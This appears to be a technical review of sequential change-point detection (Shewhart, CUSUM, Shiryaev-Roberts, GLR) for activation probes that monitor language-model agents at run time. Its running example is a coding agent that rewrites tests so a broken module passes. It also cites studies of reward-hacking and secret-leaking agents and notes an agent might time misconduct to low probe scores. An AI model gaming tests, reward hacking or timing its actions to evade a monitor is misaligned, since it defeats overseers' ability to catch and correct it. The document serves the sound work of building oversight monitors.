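# Sequential change-point detection for monitoring the internal states of language models at run time

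## Activations, long agent runs and the problem of raising an alarm in time

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting, as observations arrive one at a time, whether the process generating them has changed. It grew out of factory quality control, where an inspector has to notice that a machine has slipped out of adjustment before it makes too many bad parts. Engineers now use it to monitor power networks, seismic sensors and internet traffic, and researchers have begun to try it on language models.

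A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. It reads a task, then issues commands and reads their output until it finishes or somebody stops it. One such episode is called a run. For every token in a run, the model also computes long lists of numbers that its users never see. Some of these numbers carry information about what the model is doing, so a monitor that reads them during the run might catch trouble before it affects anyone's files.

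Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a faulty module until its tests pass. For the first 130,000 tokens of a 200,000-token run, the agent reads code and tries fixes. Then it abandons the repair and starts rewriting the tests so that the broken module passes them. Around that point, a noisy number computed from the model's internal states starts to average slightly higher. When should the monitor stop the run?

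### From activation to score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for that token, called the activation or hidden state. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, ran two models as coding agents, both with activations of 2,048 entries. A run of 200,000 tokens in either model produces about 410 million numbers at a single layer.

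A probe reduces the vector to one number. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of the activation *h* by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, so the score is *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*. To find the weights, researchers collect activations with known labels (for example, whether the code passes its tests) and fit a logistic regression, which makes *s* an estimate of the log-odds that the label is true. Silva and colleagues fitted such probes on data from 22,714 runs. Their best probe for whether the current code passed its tests reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen activation from passing code outscored one from failing code 83% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Probes also add little computation. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the model computes its activations anyway, so the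 only extra computation is the probe itself.

In the example, the probe estimates whether the agent is gaming its tests. But the activation also holds other information, such as the task and the conversation so far, all mixed together, and a probe separates it imperfectly.

### Three rates for one run

A detector works on a score stream, a sequence of single numbers in time order. The stream can have one number per token, per step or per turn. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a run as a series of steps, each made up of a context, the model's response and the tools' reply, and counts tokens from both the response and the reply towards the total. A turn is everything the agent does between one incoming message and the next.

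Monitoring an agent by step rather than by token requires a rule for summarising the token scores within each step. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) computed a score from activations at every token of an agent's reasoning, then summarised each step by the mean, the last value, the mean over the final fifth of the tokens, the difference between late and early scores, and the slope at the end. Each of these summaries discards information and delays detection.

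Suppose the example run has five turns, each with 20 steps of 2,000 tokens. The agent starts on the tests at step 66, partway through the fourth turn. A token-rate stream shows its first altered score at once. A step-rate stream shows it 2,000 tokens later, when the step ends. A turn-rate stream shows nothing until token 160,000, which is 30,000 tokens too late, and its score then combines five ordinary steps with fifteen bad ones.

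These proportions are realistic, though on the long side. Across 32,370 agent runs, *Interlock* (2026) reports a mean of about 84,000 tokens and 42 tool calls, with 5% of runs longer than about 172,000 tokens. Much larger figures often measure something else. For example, the median trial in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, used 7.6 million tokens, but most were old context that the software around the model sends again with every call.

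### The problem, stated exactly

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, break the problem into a random process, a change point at which its statistical properties change, and a decision maker who watches the process. Here the observations are the scores X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. They follow a baseline distribution f₀ before an unknown change point ν, and a different distribution f₁ from ν onwards. An alarm rule picks a time T, and whether the alarm goes off at observation *n* can depend only on X₁ to Xₙ. If T comes before ν, the alarm is false. Otherwise the detection delay is T − ν. In the example, ν is 130,001 at the token rate.

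Statisticians look for detection rules that minimize delay while holding false alarms to a set level. Both matter because a monitor could avoid any delay by halting every run at its first token, or avoid all false alarms by never halting a run. The false alarm level is often expressed as an average run length, which is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when no change occurs.

This online problem differs from the offline one because the monitor can use only past data. An engineer who opens the log the next morning has all 200,000 scores, so she can try every possible split, compare the scores on either side, and pick the split that fits best. At token 131,000, the monitor has only a thousand altered scores, and each further token it waits for more evidence gives the agent more time with the tests.

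### Why labelling each token does not settle when to stop

Treating the probe as a classifier and stopping the run at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold causes false alarms in long runs. In the example, we can rescale the scores so that they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the change, and have the mean rise to 0.5 afterwards. We also assume for now that the scores are independent. A threshold that only 1% of baseline tokens exceed still produces about 1,300 flags before the agent has done anything wrong, and the first comes around token 100 on average.

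The threshold can be raised until only one clean run in ten contains any flag. For a run of 200,000 tokens, this allows roughly one false flag per 1.9 million tokens and puts the threshold at 4.9 standard deviations. The monitor then misses the change in about two out of three runs, even with 70,000 altered tokens in each, because a typical altered token looks much like a normal one.

Combining many scores can reveal a shift that is hard to see in any one of them. The average of 2,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so a shift of 0.5 in a single step's average would be unmistakable. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates a shift of only 0.1, too small to see in a plot of the data. CUSUM, a detector that accumulates evidence across observations, raised the alarm 60 observations after the change.

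In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) makes the same criticism of detectors that look for false statements using text features and token probabilities rather than activations. Researchers grade these detectors by AUC over all tokens, which measures performance on the average token, but a user reading the output as it is generated cares how many tokens come between the first false one and the alarm. Itkin also shows that in documents of about 120 tokens, a false-alarm rate of 1% per document requires a rate near one in 10,000 per token.

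Checking less often reduces the problem of false alarms but does not remove it. If each check of a harmless run has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, then the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this calculation to activation monitors, where a 5% chance of a false alarm per check becomes a 64% chance of at least one over 20 checks.

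*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent pressed another to reveal a secret, and an activation probe scored the second agent before each of its model calls. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of harmless calls. On the test episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, it caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. However, episodes in which the agent never revealed the secret had a median of 23 scored calls, and 59% of them contained at least one flag. The figure would have been 69% if flags had occurred independently at the 5% rate, but they clustered in the same episodes. A stricter threshold, which left about 95% of these leak-free episodes unflagged, caught only 26% of the episodes with a leak. Even that 26% is slightly optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the same episodes used to measure it.

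How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Sending one call to a reviewer takes little effort, but halting an agent throws away its work. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used recorded coding runs to compare stopping unpromising attempts and starting afresh with letting them continue. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 configurations. Their monitors used text and behaviour to predict failure, not misconduct, so the result gives some idea of what is lost by interrupting an agent, but not of the benefit of catching one that is doing harm.

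### Which changes count

Suppose the coding agent opens a file containing an earlier programmer's comment about cheating the test suite. The probe score jumps for a dozen tokens and then falls back. Statisticians do not normally count this as a change point, because the stream has returned to its old behaviour. When the agent rewrites the tests, however, the score moves to a new level and stays there, which does count as a change point.

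However, how long a change has to last depends partly on whether time is counted in tokens or agent steps. The false passages in Itkin's data average about 11 tokens, which gives a token-rate detector several observations but is only a small part of one agent step. Seriously harmful behavior can also be brief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A detector that requires a persistent shift could easily miss actions like these.

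Distinguishing a change in the model's behaviour from a change in its task is harder. Suppose the user's second message, at step 21, asks the agent to replace some outdated tests before continuing the repair. The agent edits the tests, the activations shift, and the probe score rises. An alarm at step 22 would correctly detect a change in the distribution, but it would be useless as a warning because the agent is doing what the user asked. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several other sources of shift, including prompts, tools, the retrieval system and model updates. A detector that reads only one score cannot tell these sources apart.

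A high activation score may not mean bad conduct either. Wilhelm and Kao fine-tuned models on different shares of reward-hacking examples (earning a high mark without doing the task) and let them act in a text game that offered ways to cheat. Among the Qwen models, the one trained entirely on such examples had the highest average activation score, but the one that cheated most, in 45% of its actions, had been trained on an even mixture of hacking and ordinary examples. The probe picked up something closer to a disposition than to an act, and the situation partly determined whether the model acted on it.

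### Independence and stationarity

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the scores are independent and stationary. Independence means that one score carries no information about the next, once the distribution is known. Stationarity means that, apart from the change itself, the scores' statistical behaviour does not vary with time, so scores at token 100,000 look like scores at token 1,000. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the earliest formulations of the problem as having independent draws from one known distribution before the change and from another known distribution after it.

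There is reason to doubt both for activations. A model computes each activation from the preceding tokens, so neighbouring activations share nearly all of their context. If the 2,000 scores in one step of the example carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 0.022, and the shift that earlier seemed unmistakable would be barely twice the standard deviation.

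On stationarity, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, scored each token for reward hacking in stretches of reasoning up to 512 tokens long. The score started high and declined in a Llama model, and climbed towards the end in a Qwen model, although no one had switched the models' behaviour partway through. A detector that assumes a flat baseline could flag the Qwen pattern as a change. However, these models' training data included reward-hacking examples. Models fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions kept low scores at every reasoning length, so the experiment does not show that a well-behaved agent has a moving baseline. Long agent runs also last for far more than 512 tokens.

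### Four views on what to build

Researchers disagree about how to build an alarm under these conditions. One approach is to accumulate evidence from hidden states by feeding probe scores into a classical detector such as CUSUM. A second is to improve the score itself and smooth it with simple methods. Kramár and colleagues did this in work that informed probes now running in Google's Gemini, although they scored users' inputs rather than agent runs. A third is to use tests that do not require known distributions. *E-valuator* (2025) takes a similar approach, applying sequential hypothesis testing to the scores of agent verifiers. A fourth is to monitor the agent's observable behaviour. Dubey (2026) does this in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, using records of each step's output and tool calls, but concedes that activations work better for anyone with access to the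 model's weights.

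## The classical detectors and the trade between false alarms and delay

The classical detectors all start from the same comparison. Given a baseline distribution f₀ and a post-change distribution f₁, the log-likelihood ratio of one observation *x* is

z(x) = ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ].

The log-likelihood ratio log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₀ and f₁ are the densities before and after the change, is positive when the observation x is more probable after the change and negative when it is more probable before. Its average is −D(f₀‖f₁) before the change and D(f₁‖f₀) after it, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average therefore goes from negative to positive when the distribution changes, and the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* derives all its detectors from that fact.

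Most of what follows uses one example. The scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean rises from 0 to 1 at the change point. Both distributions are known. The log-likelihood ratio for a score x is then z = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − ½, which averages −½ before the change and +½ after it, so the divergence is ½ nat. A probe that separated tokens this well would have an AUC of about 0.76, somewhat below that of Silva and colleagues' best probe.

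### Shewhart's limit

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart for factory inspectors, who plot each measurement and raise an alarm when one falls outside a fixed limit:

T = min{ n : Xₙ ≥ c }.

This chart is the token-by-token threshold from the previous section. If a clean observation exceeds *c* with probability *p*, the mean time to a false alarm is 1/*p* observations. The rule uses only the latest measurement, so even a thousand scores just below *c* bring it no closer to an alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that the chart is still widely used because it is simple, but that its delays in detecting small changes can be unacceptable.

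Inspectors can also chart the average of each group of N items, with a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, or a geometric moving average, in which the weight of each observation fades as new ones arrive: gₙ = (1 − λ)gₙ₋₁ + λzₙ. Both methods need a setting (N or λ) that suits the size of the change.

### Wald's test and Page's restart

In the 1940s Abraham Wald studied a problem with no change point: deciding whether all the observations come from f₀ or all come from f₁, using as few as possible. His sequential probability ratio test adds up the log-likelihood ratios, Sₙ = z₁ + … + zₙ, and keeps sampling while the sum lies between −b and a. It accepts f₁ when Sₙ reaches a and f₀ when Sₙ falls to −b.

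The two boundaries determine the two error rates. If we ignore the small amount by which the sum overshoots a boundary, the probability of wrongly accepting f₁ is (1 − e⁻ᵇ)/(eᵃ − e⁻ᵇ), and the probability of wrongly accepting f₀ is (1 − e⁻ᵃ)/(eᵇ − e⁻ᵃ). Setting both a and b to ln 99, about 4.6, makes each error rate 1%. In the Gaussian example, the test then needs about 9 observations on average, while a test with a fixed sample size needs 22. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates has a smaller expected sample size under either hypothesis. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (Roda-Salichs, Gasbarri and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to a magnetic-field sensor made of rubidium atoms, where stopping early gives a faster reading.

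Wald's test does badly when the distribution changes partway through. Suppose we drop the lower boundary so that monitoring can continue. After 1,000 clean observations the sum is near −500, and after the change it takes about another 1,000 observations just to bring it back to zero.

E. S. Page solved this in 1954. He placed the lower boundary at zero and restarted the test every time the sum fell to it. The result is CUSUM:

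Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + zₙ), W₀ = 0, T = min{ n : Wₙ ≥ h }.

If five scores from the example are 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1, subtracting ½ gives increments of −0.2, −1.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.6, so W takes the values 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9. The detector stores one number and does one addition per observation, however long the run.

Wₙ also equals the largest value of z_k + … + zₙ over all starting points *k* (or zero, if every such sum is negative). CUSUM therefore compares "no change yet" with the most likely change point so far. Roda-Salichs and colleagues point out that the starting point that gives the maximum is also a good estimate of when the change happened. An engineer who receives an alarm at token 130,100 can find where W last left zero and start reading the log there.

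### Shiryaev's posterior and the Shiryaev-Roberts sum

Albert Shiryaev treated the change point as random. In his model, each new observation has a fixed probability ρ of being the first altered one, given that the change has not happened yet. Bayes' rule then gives the probability pₙ that the change has already occurred. The update has two steps. First the detector allows for a change at the new observation, q = pₙ₋₁ + (1 − pₙ₋₁)ρ. Then it weighs in the observation itself, with L = f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ):

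pₙ = qL / (qL + 1 − q), p₀ = 0, T = min{ n : pₙ ≥ A }.

At the alarm, the probability that nothing has changed is at most 1 − A, where A is the threshold, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps the false-alarm probability to at most 1%. Shiryaev proved that when the threshold makes the false-alarm probability exactly equal to the permitted level, no other rule within that limit has a shorter average delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule on the same Gaussian shift with ρ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.99. The false-alarm probability was 0.56% and the average delay was 13.9 observations.

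The value of ρ is hard to choose. Records of past failures may provide it for a machine part, but for a coding agent it would be the per-token probability that misconduct begins, which surely varies with the task. A bad guess can seriously impair the detector, because when ρ is large relative to the divergence, the posterior depends more on elapsed time than on the observations.

Letting ρ shrink to zero, after rescaling the posterior odds, removes the prior. What remains is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic:

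Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)Lₙ, R₀ = 0, T = min{ n : Rₙ ≥ B }.

Written out, Rₙ is the sum, over every possible starting point *k*, of the likelihood ratio of the observations from *k* to *n*. CUSUM keeps only the largest of these terms. Adding them has a practical benefit, because it makes the false-alarm guarantee easy to prove. Before the change, L has mean 1, so on average Rₙ rises by exactly 1 per observation, and the mean alarm time equals the mean value of R at the alarm. That value is at least B. A threshold of 10,000 therefore guarantees at least 10,000 observations between false alarms on average, with no simulation. (E-detectors extend this kind of argument to streams whose distributions are unknown.)

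### When the post-change distribution is unknown

So far every rule has needed f₁. In practice an engineer may have thousands of clean runs and almost no examples of the behaviour she wants to catch. The generalized likelihood ratio replaces the unknown distribution with whichever member of a family fits best. If f_θ is the distribution with parameter θ, the statistic is

Gₙ = max over k ≤ n and θ of Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ ln [ f_θ(Xᵢ) / f₀(Xᵢ) ], T = min{ n : Gₙ ≥ c }.

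For a Gaussian score with an unknown new mean, the best-fitting mean is the average of the scores since *k*. If *m* scores have arrived since *k* and they sum to Σ, the inner maximum is Σ²/(2m), and the detector takes the largest such value over all *k*.

In the limit of rare false alarms, the generalized likelihood ratio rule detects a change of any size as fast, to first order, as a CUSUM designed for that size. But it has no simple recursion. At token 100,000 there are 100,000 possible starting points, each with its own best fit, so practical versions search only a window of recent ones. The rule can also fit noise, so it needs a higher threshold to limit false alarms. Alternatives are to average the likelihood ratio over a prior on θ instead of maximising it, or to run an ordinary CUSUM designed for the least favourable change in some range. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this CUSUM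 can significantly outperform the generalized likelihood ratio at moderate false-alarm rates.

Fitting adds more delay as the number of dimensions grows. Itkin, whose detectors process text token by token to detect the start of false passages, tried a generalized likelihood ratio on 64 numbers from inside a small recurrent network. The network's inputs were text features and output probabilities, so the 64 numbers were not the language model's activations. Among the passages it detected, the generalized likelihood ratio had an average delay of 18.1 tokens, compared with 11.5 for a CUSUM on the network's single output score and 12.7 for a CUSUM on a fixed linear combination of the 64 numbers.

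### Measuring false alarms and delay

The average run length (ARL) is E∞[T], where ∞ means that no change ever occurs. It does not guarantee a period of that length without false alarms. With a high threshold, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so a detector with an ARL of 10,000 has about a 63% chance of a false alarm within its first 10,000 observations.

Delay is harder to reduce to one number, because it depends on when the change comes and on what the detector has seen by then. Gary Lorden's measure takes the worst of both:

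worst-case delay = sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[ (T − ν + 1)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν₋₁ ].

The formula gives the average delay for the change point ν and the earlier scores that make it longest. "Ess sup" is the maximum, ignoring histories of probability zero. The extra 1 counts the observation that sets off the alarm, and the delays calculated below for the Gaussian examples include it too. The CUSUM statistic cannot go below zero, so the least favourable history is one that leaves it at zero, and the worst-case delay is the average delay for a change at the first observation.

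Critics find Lorden's measure too pessimistic. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak instead averaged the delay over the scores before the change, given that no alarm had yet gone off, and took the worst case only over the change point. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an interpretation of the difference, due to George Moustakides, in which an adversary picks the moment of change to make detection slow. The delay is Lorden's if the adversary can see the observations and Pollak's if it knows only how the detector performs in general. For a monitored agent, Lorden's measure would fit the case in which the agent can infer its own probe score and wait for a low one.

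Neither measure depends on how early a false alarm is. *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (Cooper and Meyn, 2026) gives the example of a car whose engine makes odd noises for an hour before it seizes. An alarm ten minutes before the failure is formally false but useful to the driver. The paper's criterion penalises an alarm in proportion to how far it precedes the change. This seems sensible when an agent's reasoning turns towards misconduct some time before its first harmful action, provided the change point is defined as that action.

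### Lorden's floor and Moustakides's theorem

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, found how short the worst-case delay can be. As the ARL grows, every detector satisfies

worst-case delay ≥ [ ln(ARL) / D(f₁‖f₀) ] (1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero. CUSUM attains this floor in the limit. The reason is fairly intuitive. With threshold *h*, CUSUM has an ARL of at least eʰ, so a threshold of ln(ARL) is high enough. After the change the statistic climbs by D per observation on average, and covers the distance in about ln(ARL)/D observations.

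The delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, which helps when monitoring long runs. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, to the evidence needed to raise an alarm. The delay is also inversely proportional to the divergence, so doubling the score's divergence halves the delay.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed Lorden's requirement that the ARL be large, proving that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay under Lorden's measure of any rule with the same ARL. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) states this result for every ARL above 1. Lorden's and Moustakides's theorems both assume independent observations, with one known distribution before the change and another after it, and a detector that uses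 the true log-likelihood ratio. Lorden's also needs a finite, non-zero divergence between the two distributions. Later work extends the asymptotic result to correlated observations, but the detector must then know how each observation depends on past ones.

Other criteria favour Shiryaev-Roberts, which is exactly optimal when the change lies in the distant future and the detector restarts after each of many earlier false alarms. It also minimises the delay averaged over all possible change points, which *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) contrasts with CUSUM's optimality in the worst case. A company that dismisses false alarms and keeps monitoring a whole fleet of agents is closer to the setting with repeated false alarms, while a monitor whose alarm ends the run is closer to Lorden's.

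Pollak's version of the problem stayed open much longer. Researchers had near-optimal rules for large ARLs, including Shiryaev-Roberts procedures that start from a value above zero, but they had exact solutions only for special cases. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved the problem for every finite ARL above 1. For a given worst delay, Tajer computes the largest ARL that any rule can achieve, then raises the permitted delay until that ARL reaches the target. Rules that come arbitrarily close to the optimum use the recursion Mₙ = ωₙ + LₙMₙ₋₁, where both ωₙ and the alarm threshold may vary with time. If both are constant, the rule is a Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. For one model with binary observations, Tajer proved that the optimum is strictly better than any Shiryaev-Roberts rule with a constant threshold, whatever its starting value.

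For monitoring activations, though, the choice among these rules probably matters little. The detection delays of CUSUM and the Shiryaev-Roberts family share the leading term ln(ARL)/D, and the remaining differences become negligible as the ARL grows.

### The Gaussian example worked through

Suppose we want an ARL of 10,000 in the example where the mean rises from 0 to 1.

A single-observation limit must be set at *c* = 3.719 for clean scores to cross it with probability 1/10,000. After the change the mean is 1, so a score must exceed its mean by 2.719 standard deviations to cross the limit. This happens with probability 0.003274, so the average delay is 1/0.003274, or about 305 observations.

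For CUSUM, the first-order formula gives ln(10,000)/½ = 9.21/0.5, or about 18 observations.

A closer figure comes from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. For increments with standard deviation 1 and mean Δ, the average time for CUSUM to reach its threshold is about

[ exp(−2Δu) + 2Δu − 1 ] / (2Δ²), with u = h + 1.166.

The 1.166 corrects for the sum moving in jumps, which overshoot both the threshold and zero. Before the change Δ = −½, and the formula becomes 2(eᵘ − u − 1). Setting this equal to 10,000 gives u = 8.52, so the threshold *h* is 7.35. After the change Δ = +½, and the formula becomes 2(e⁻ᵘ + u − 1) = 2 × 7.52, or about 15 observations.

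CUSUM's delay can fall below Lorden's floor of 18 because the floor holds only in the limit as the ARL grows. Here, the leading term overstates the delay by about 3.4 observations at any large ARL, an error that matters less as the delay grows. CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's measure, so the true minimum delay at an ARL of 10,000 is about 15. The simple choice of threshold is cautious for a similar reason. Setting *h* to ln(10,000) = 9.21 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000, but the actual ARL is about 64,000, and the delay rises to nearly 19.

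| ARL | Single-observation limit | CUSUM (Siegmund) | ln(ARL)/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 305 | 15.0 | 18.4 |
| 1,000,000 | about 11,500 | 24.2 | 27.6 |

Much of CUSUM's advantage in this table comes from combining observations. Shewhart's chart on averages of 10 scores, again with an ARL of 10,000, detects the change in about 19 observations if the change falls at the start of a group, and in about 23 if it falls at an unfavorable point inside one. Both delays are not far behind CUSUM's 15. Groups of 10 suit a shift of one standard deviation, but a much smaller shift would need longer groups.

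For the coding agent of the previous section, the score rose by only half a standard deviation, so the divergence is ⅛ nat. At the same ARL as before, 1.9 million tokens, Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of about 91 tokens, whereas the single-token threshold usually missed the change. CUSUM would therefore stop the agent within a twentieth of a step if the scores were independent and the distributions known, but activations satisfy neither condition.

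### When the increment is not the log-likelihood ratio

Nobody knows the true distributions of a probe score in a long agent run. What an engineer can do is feed CUSUM some other increment, typically Y = s − k, where *s* is the probe score and *k* a constant called the reference value:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Yₙ).

Much of the theory survives, as long as Y has a negative mean before the change and a positive mean after it. (In what follows, *h* is still the alarm threshold and *w* is an exponent. They have nothing to do with the activation and probe weights that these letters stood for earlier.)

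The negative mean before the change keeps false alarms rare by repeatedly pulling the statistic W back to zero, so only an unusual run of high scores can raise it to the threshold *h*. If this mean were positive, W would climb steadily and reach *h* after about h/E₀[Y] observations in every clean run. For example, suppose a detector sums a probe's raw probabilities, which are never negative and average 0.1 on harmless tokens. With a threshold of 10, it would raise a false alarm after about 100 harmless tokens, and doubling the threshold would only double that time.

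A mean of exactly zero is not much better, because Siegmund's formula then reduces to u², which is about 73 observations for the threshold of 7.35. The same threshold gave an ARL of 10,000 when the mean was −½, so a baseline half a standard deviation higher than expected makes false alarms more than 100 times as frequent.

With a negative mean, the ARL grows exponentially with the threshold. To see how fast, define *w* as the positive number that solves

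E₀[ exp(wY) ] = 1.

Such a number exists under mild conditions. As a function of *v*, E₀[exp(vY)] equals 1 at *v* = 0 and has slope E₀[Y] there. If that slope is negative, the curve dips below 1 as *v* increases from 0. It eventually rises because Y is sometimes positive, and because it is convex, it crosses 1 exactly once more, at *w*. If E₀[Y] is zero or positive, the curve does not dip as *v* increases from 0, and there is no such crossing.

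Now follow W from zero until it either reaches *h* or falls back to zero, and call this one attempt. Let S be the sum of the increments during the attempt. Since exp(wY) has mean 1, the product of these factors, exp(wS), also has mean 1 at each step, and its mean when the attempt ends is at most 1. An attempt that reaches the threshold makes exp(wS) at least exp(wh). The probability of reaching it can therefore be no more than exp(−wh). On average it takes at least exp(wh) attempts to produce a false alarm, and each lasts at least one observation, so

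ARL ≥ exp(wh).

For large thresholds, the ARL is also at most a constant times exp(wh). Itkin omits the constant, which is fine for first-order calculations, but it matters when setting a threshold in practice. In the Gaussian example, the constant is about 6.4, the ratio of 10,000 to exp(7.35).

After the change the statistic climbs by E₁[Y] per observation, so the delay is about h/E₁[Y]. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection*, derive the same delay for general increments, together with a false-alarm cost that falls exponentially as the threshold rises. Since *h* is about ln(ARL)/w, eliminating it links the two:

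delay ≈ ln(ARL) / I, where I = w·E₁[Y].

The information rate I replaces the divergence in Lorden's formula and measures how much usable evidence this CUSUM gets from each observation. When z is the true log-likelihood ratio, E₀[exp(z)] = 1, because the average of f₁/f₀ under f₀ is the total probability under f₁. So w = 1 and I = D(f₁‖f₀).

No other increment does better. Let g(x) = f₀(x)·exp(wY(x)). By the definition of *w* this adds up to 1, so *g* is itself a probability distribution, the one for which wY would be the correct log-likelihood ratio. A line of algebra then gives

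I = D(f₁‖f₀) − D(f₁‖g).

The detector's loss is exactly the divergence between the real post-change distribution and *g*, the distribution that its increment implies. Cooper and Meyn (2026) obtain the same loss for a broader class of models that includes correlated observations. They also interpret *g* as the distribution that clean observations appear to follow just before a false alarm.

The delay depends on the reference value k as well as the score. In the Gaussian example with Y = x − k, solving for the exponent gives w = 2k, so the information rate I is 2k(1 − k). The rate peaks at ½ when k is halfway between the two means, which gives a first-order delay of 18 at an ARL of 10,000. With k = 0.25 the rate falls to 0.375 and the delay rises to 25. With k = 0.9 the delay is 51. Itkin states that I reaches the divergence if and only if the score is a linear function of the log-likelihood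 ratio (up to a constant), but this example shows that linearity is not sufficient, because the reference value must also be right.

Misjudging the size of the change has a similar effect. If the mean rises by only 0.5 but the detector uses k = 0.5, the right value for a rise of 1, the increments average zero after the change and the formula h/E₁[Y] gives an infinite delay. The actual delay is about 73 observations, because random fluctuations still carry the statistic to the threshold, compared with 49 for a CUSUM designed for the smaller shift. Underestimating the change adds less delay. If the mean rises by 2, the same detector still gains 1.5 of the available 2 nats per observation. Designing for the smallest change worth catching is therefore safer.

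Rescaling the increments does not change the information rate I. If every increment doubles, *w* halves and E₁[Y] doubles, so I stays the same, although the threshold must double too. Recalibrating a probe by dividing its log-odds by a constant therefore cannot speed up detection. Detection speed depends on how far apart the score's averages before and after the change are, relative to its noise. When the increments are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and average −m before the change and +m after it, the information rate is 2m²/σ². A score with twice the separation for the same noise detects the change in about a quarter of the time.

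Itkin measured how much information a trained score loses. The features, 33 numbers per token from text statistics and output probabilities, had an estimated divergence of 3.5 nats. At an ARL of 100 tokens, this gives a first-order lower bound on delay of 1.3 tokens. The learned score had w = 0.95 and a post-change mean of 0.82, so its information rate was 0.78 nats, less than a quarter of the divergence. The predicted delay at that rate is 5.9 tokens. The actual delay averaged 11.5 tokens, counting only the 24% of false passages that the detector caught. When Itkin counted each miss as lasting to the end of the document, average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens.

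These figures are rough. The formulas hold for high thresholds and long delays, but here the ARL was only 100 and the lower bound on delay was one or two tokens. Successive scores were also strongly correlated. But the shortfall in the score was hard to reduce. Reshaping the score with a fitted monotone curve raised the information rate only from 0.78 to 0.87, and adding features that carried new information about the false passages did not raise it by more than the variation between training runs.

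## The case for running classical detectors on hidden states

The detection delay of a CUSUM depends on how much information its score carries per observation, and a model's hidden states are an obvious source of an informative score. On this view, a probe that reads those states and passes its output to a CUSUM provides most of what a working monitor needs.

### Weak evidence, early evidence and low cost

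A probe that is nearly useless on single tokens can still support a fast alarm. If the scores are again Gaussian and the probe's AUC is only 0.55, the divergence is 0.016 nats per token. By Lorden's formula, a CUSUM on independent scores of this quality, set to average one false alarm per million tokens, would detect the change in about 875 tokens. That is less than half of one 2,000-token step in the coding example.

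An engineer can use the same formula to check a probe before building anything around it. If ln(ARL)/D is longer than the harm takes, no detector reading that score will be fast enough, and she needs a better score. However, the figure of 875 tokens depends heavily on the tokens being independent. If 2,000 tokens carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the delay would be 87,500 tokens, which is more than the 70,000 left in the example run after the change.

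Averaging the scores over a run does not build up evidence in this way. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) shows that if every turn of a conversation has the same score, any weighted average equals that score, however many turns there are, so four suspicious turns scoring 0.5 each never reach a threshold of 0.7. Corll's scores come from text patterns, not activations. Averages also dilute a late change. Wilhelm and colleagues average their activation-based probabilities over a whole stretch of reasoning and compare the result with 0.5, which is reasonable for short stretches in which nothing changes. If the probability averaged 0.1 during the example agent's 130,000 honest tokens and 0.6 afterwards, the average at the end of the run would be only 0.275. A CUSUM with a reference value of 0.35 would gain 0.25 per token on average after the change, regardless of how long the agent had behaved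 well.

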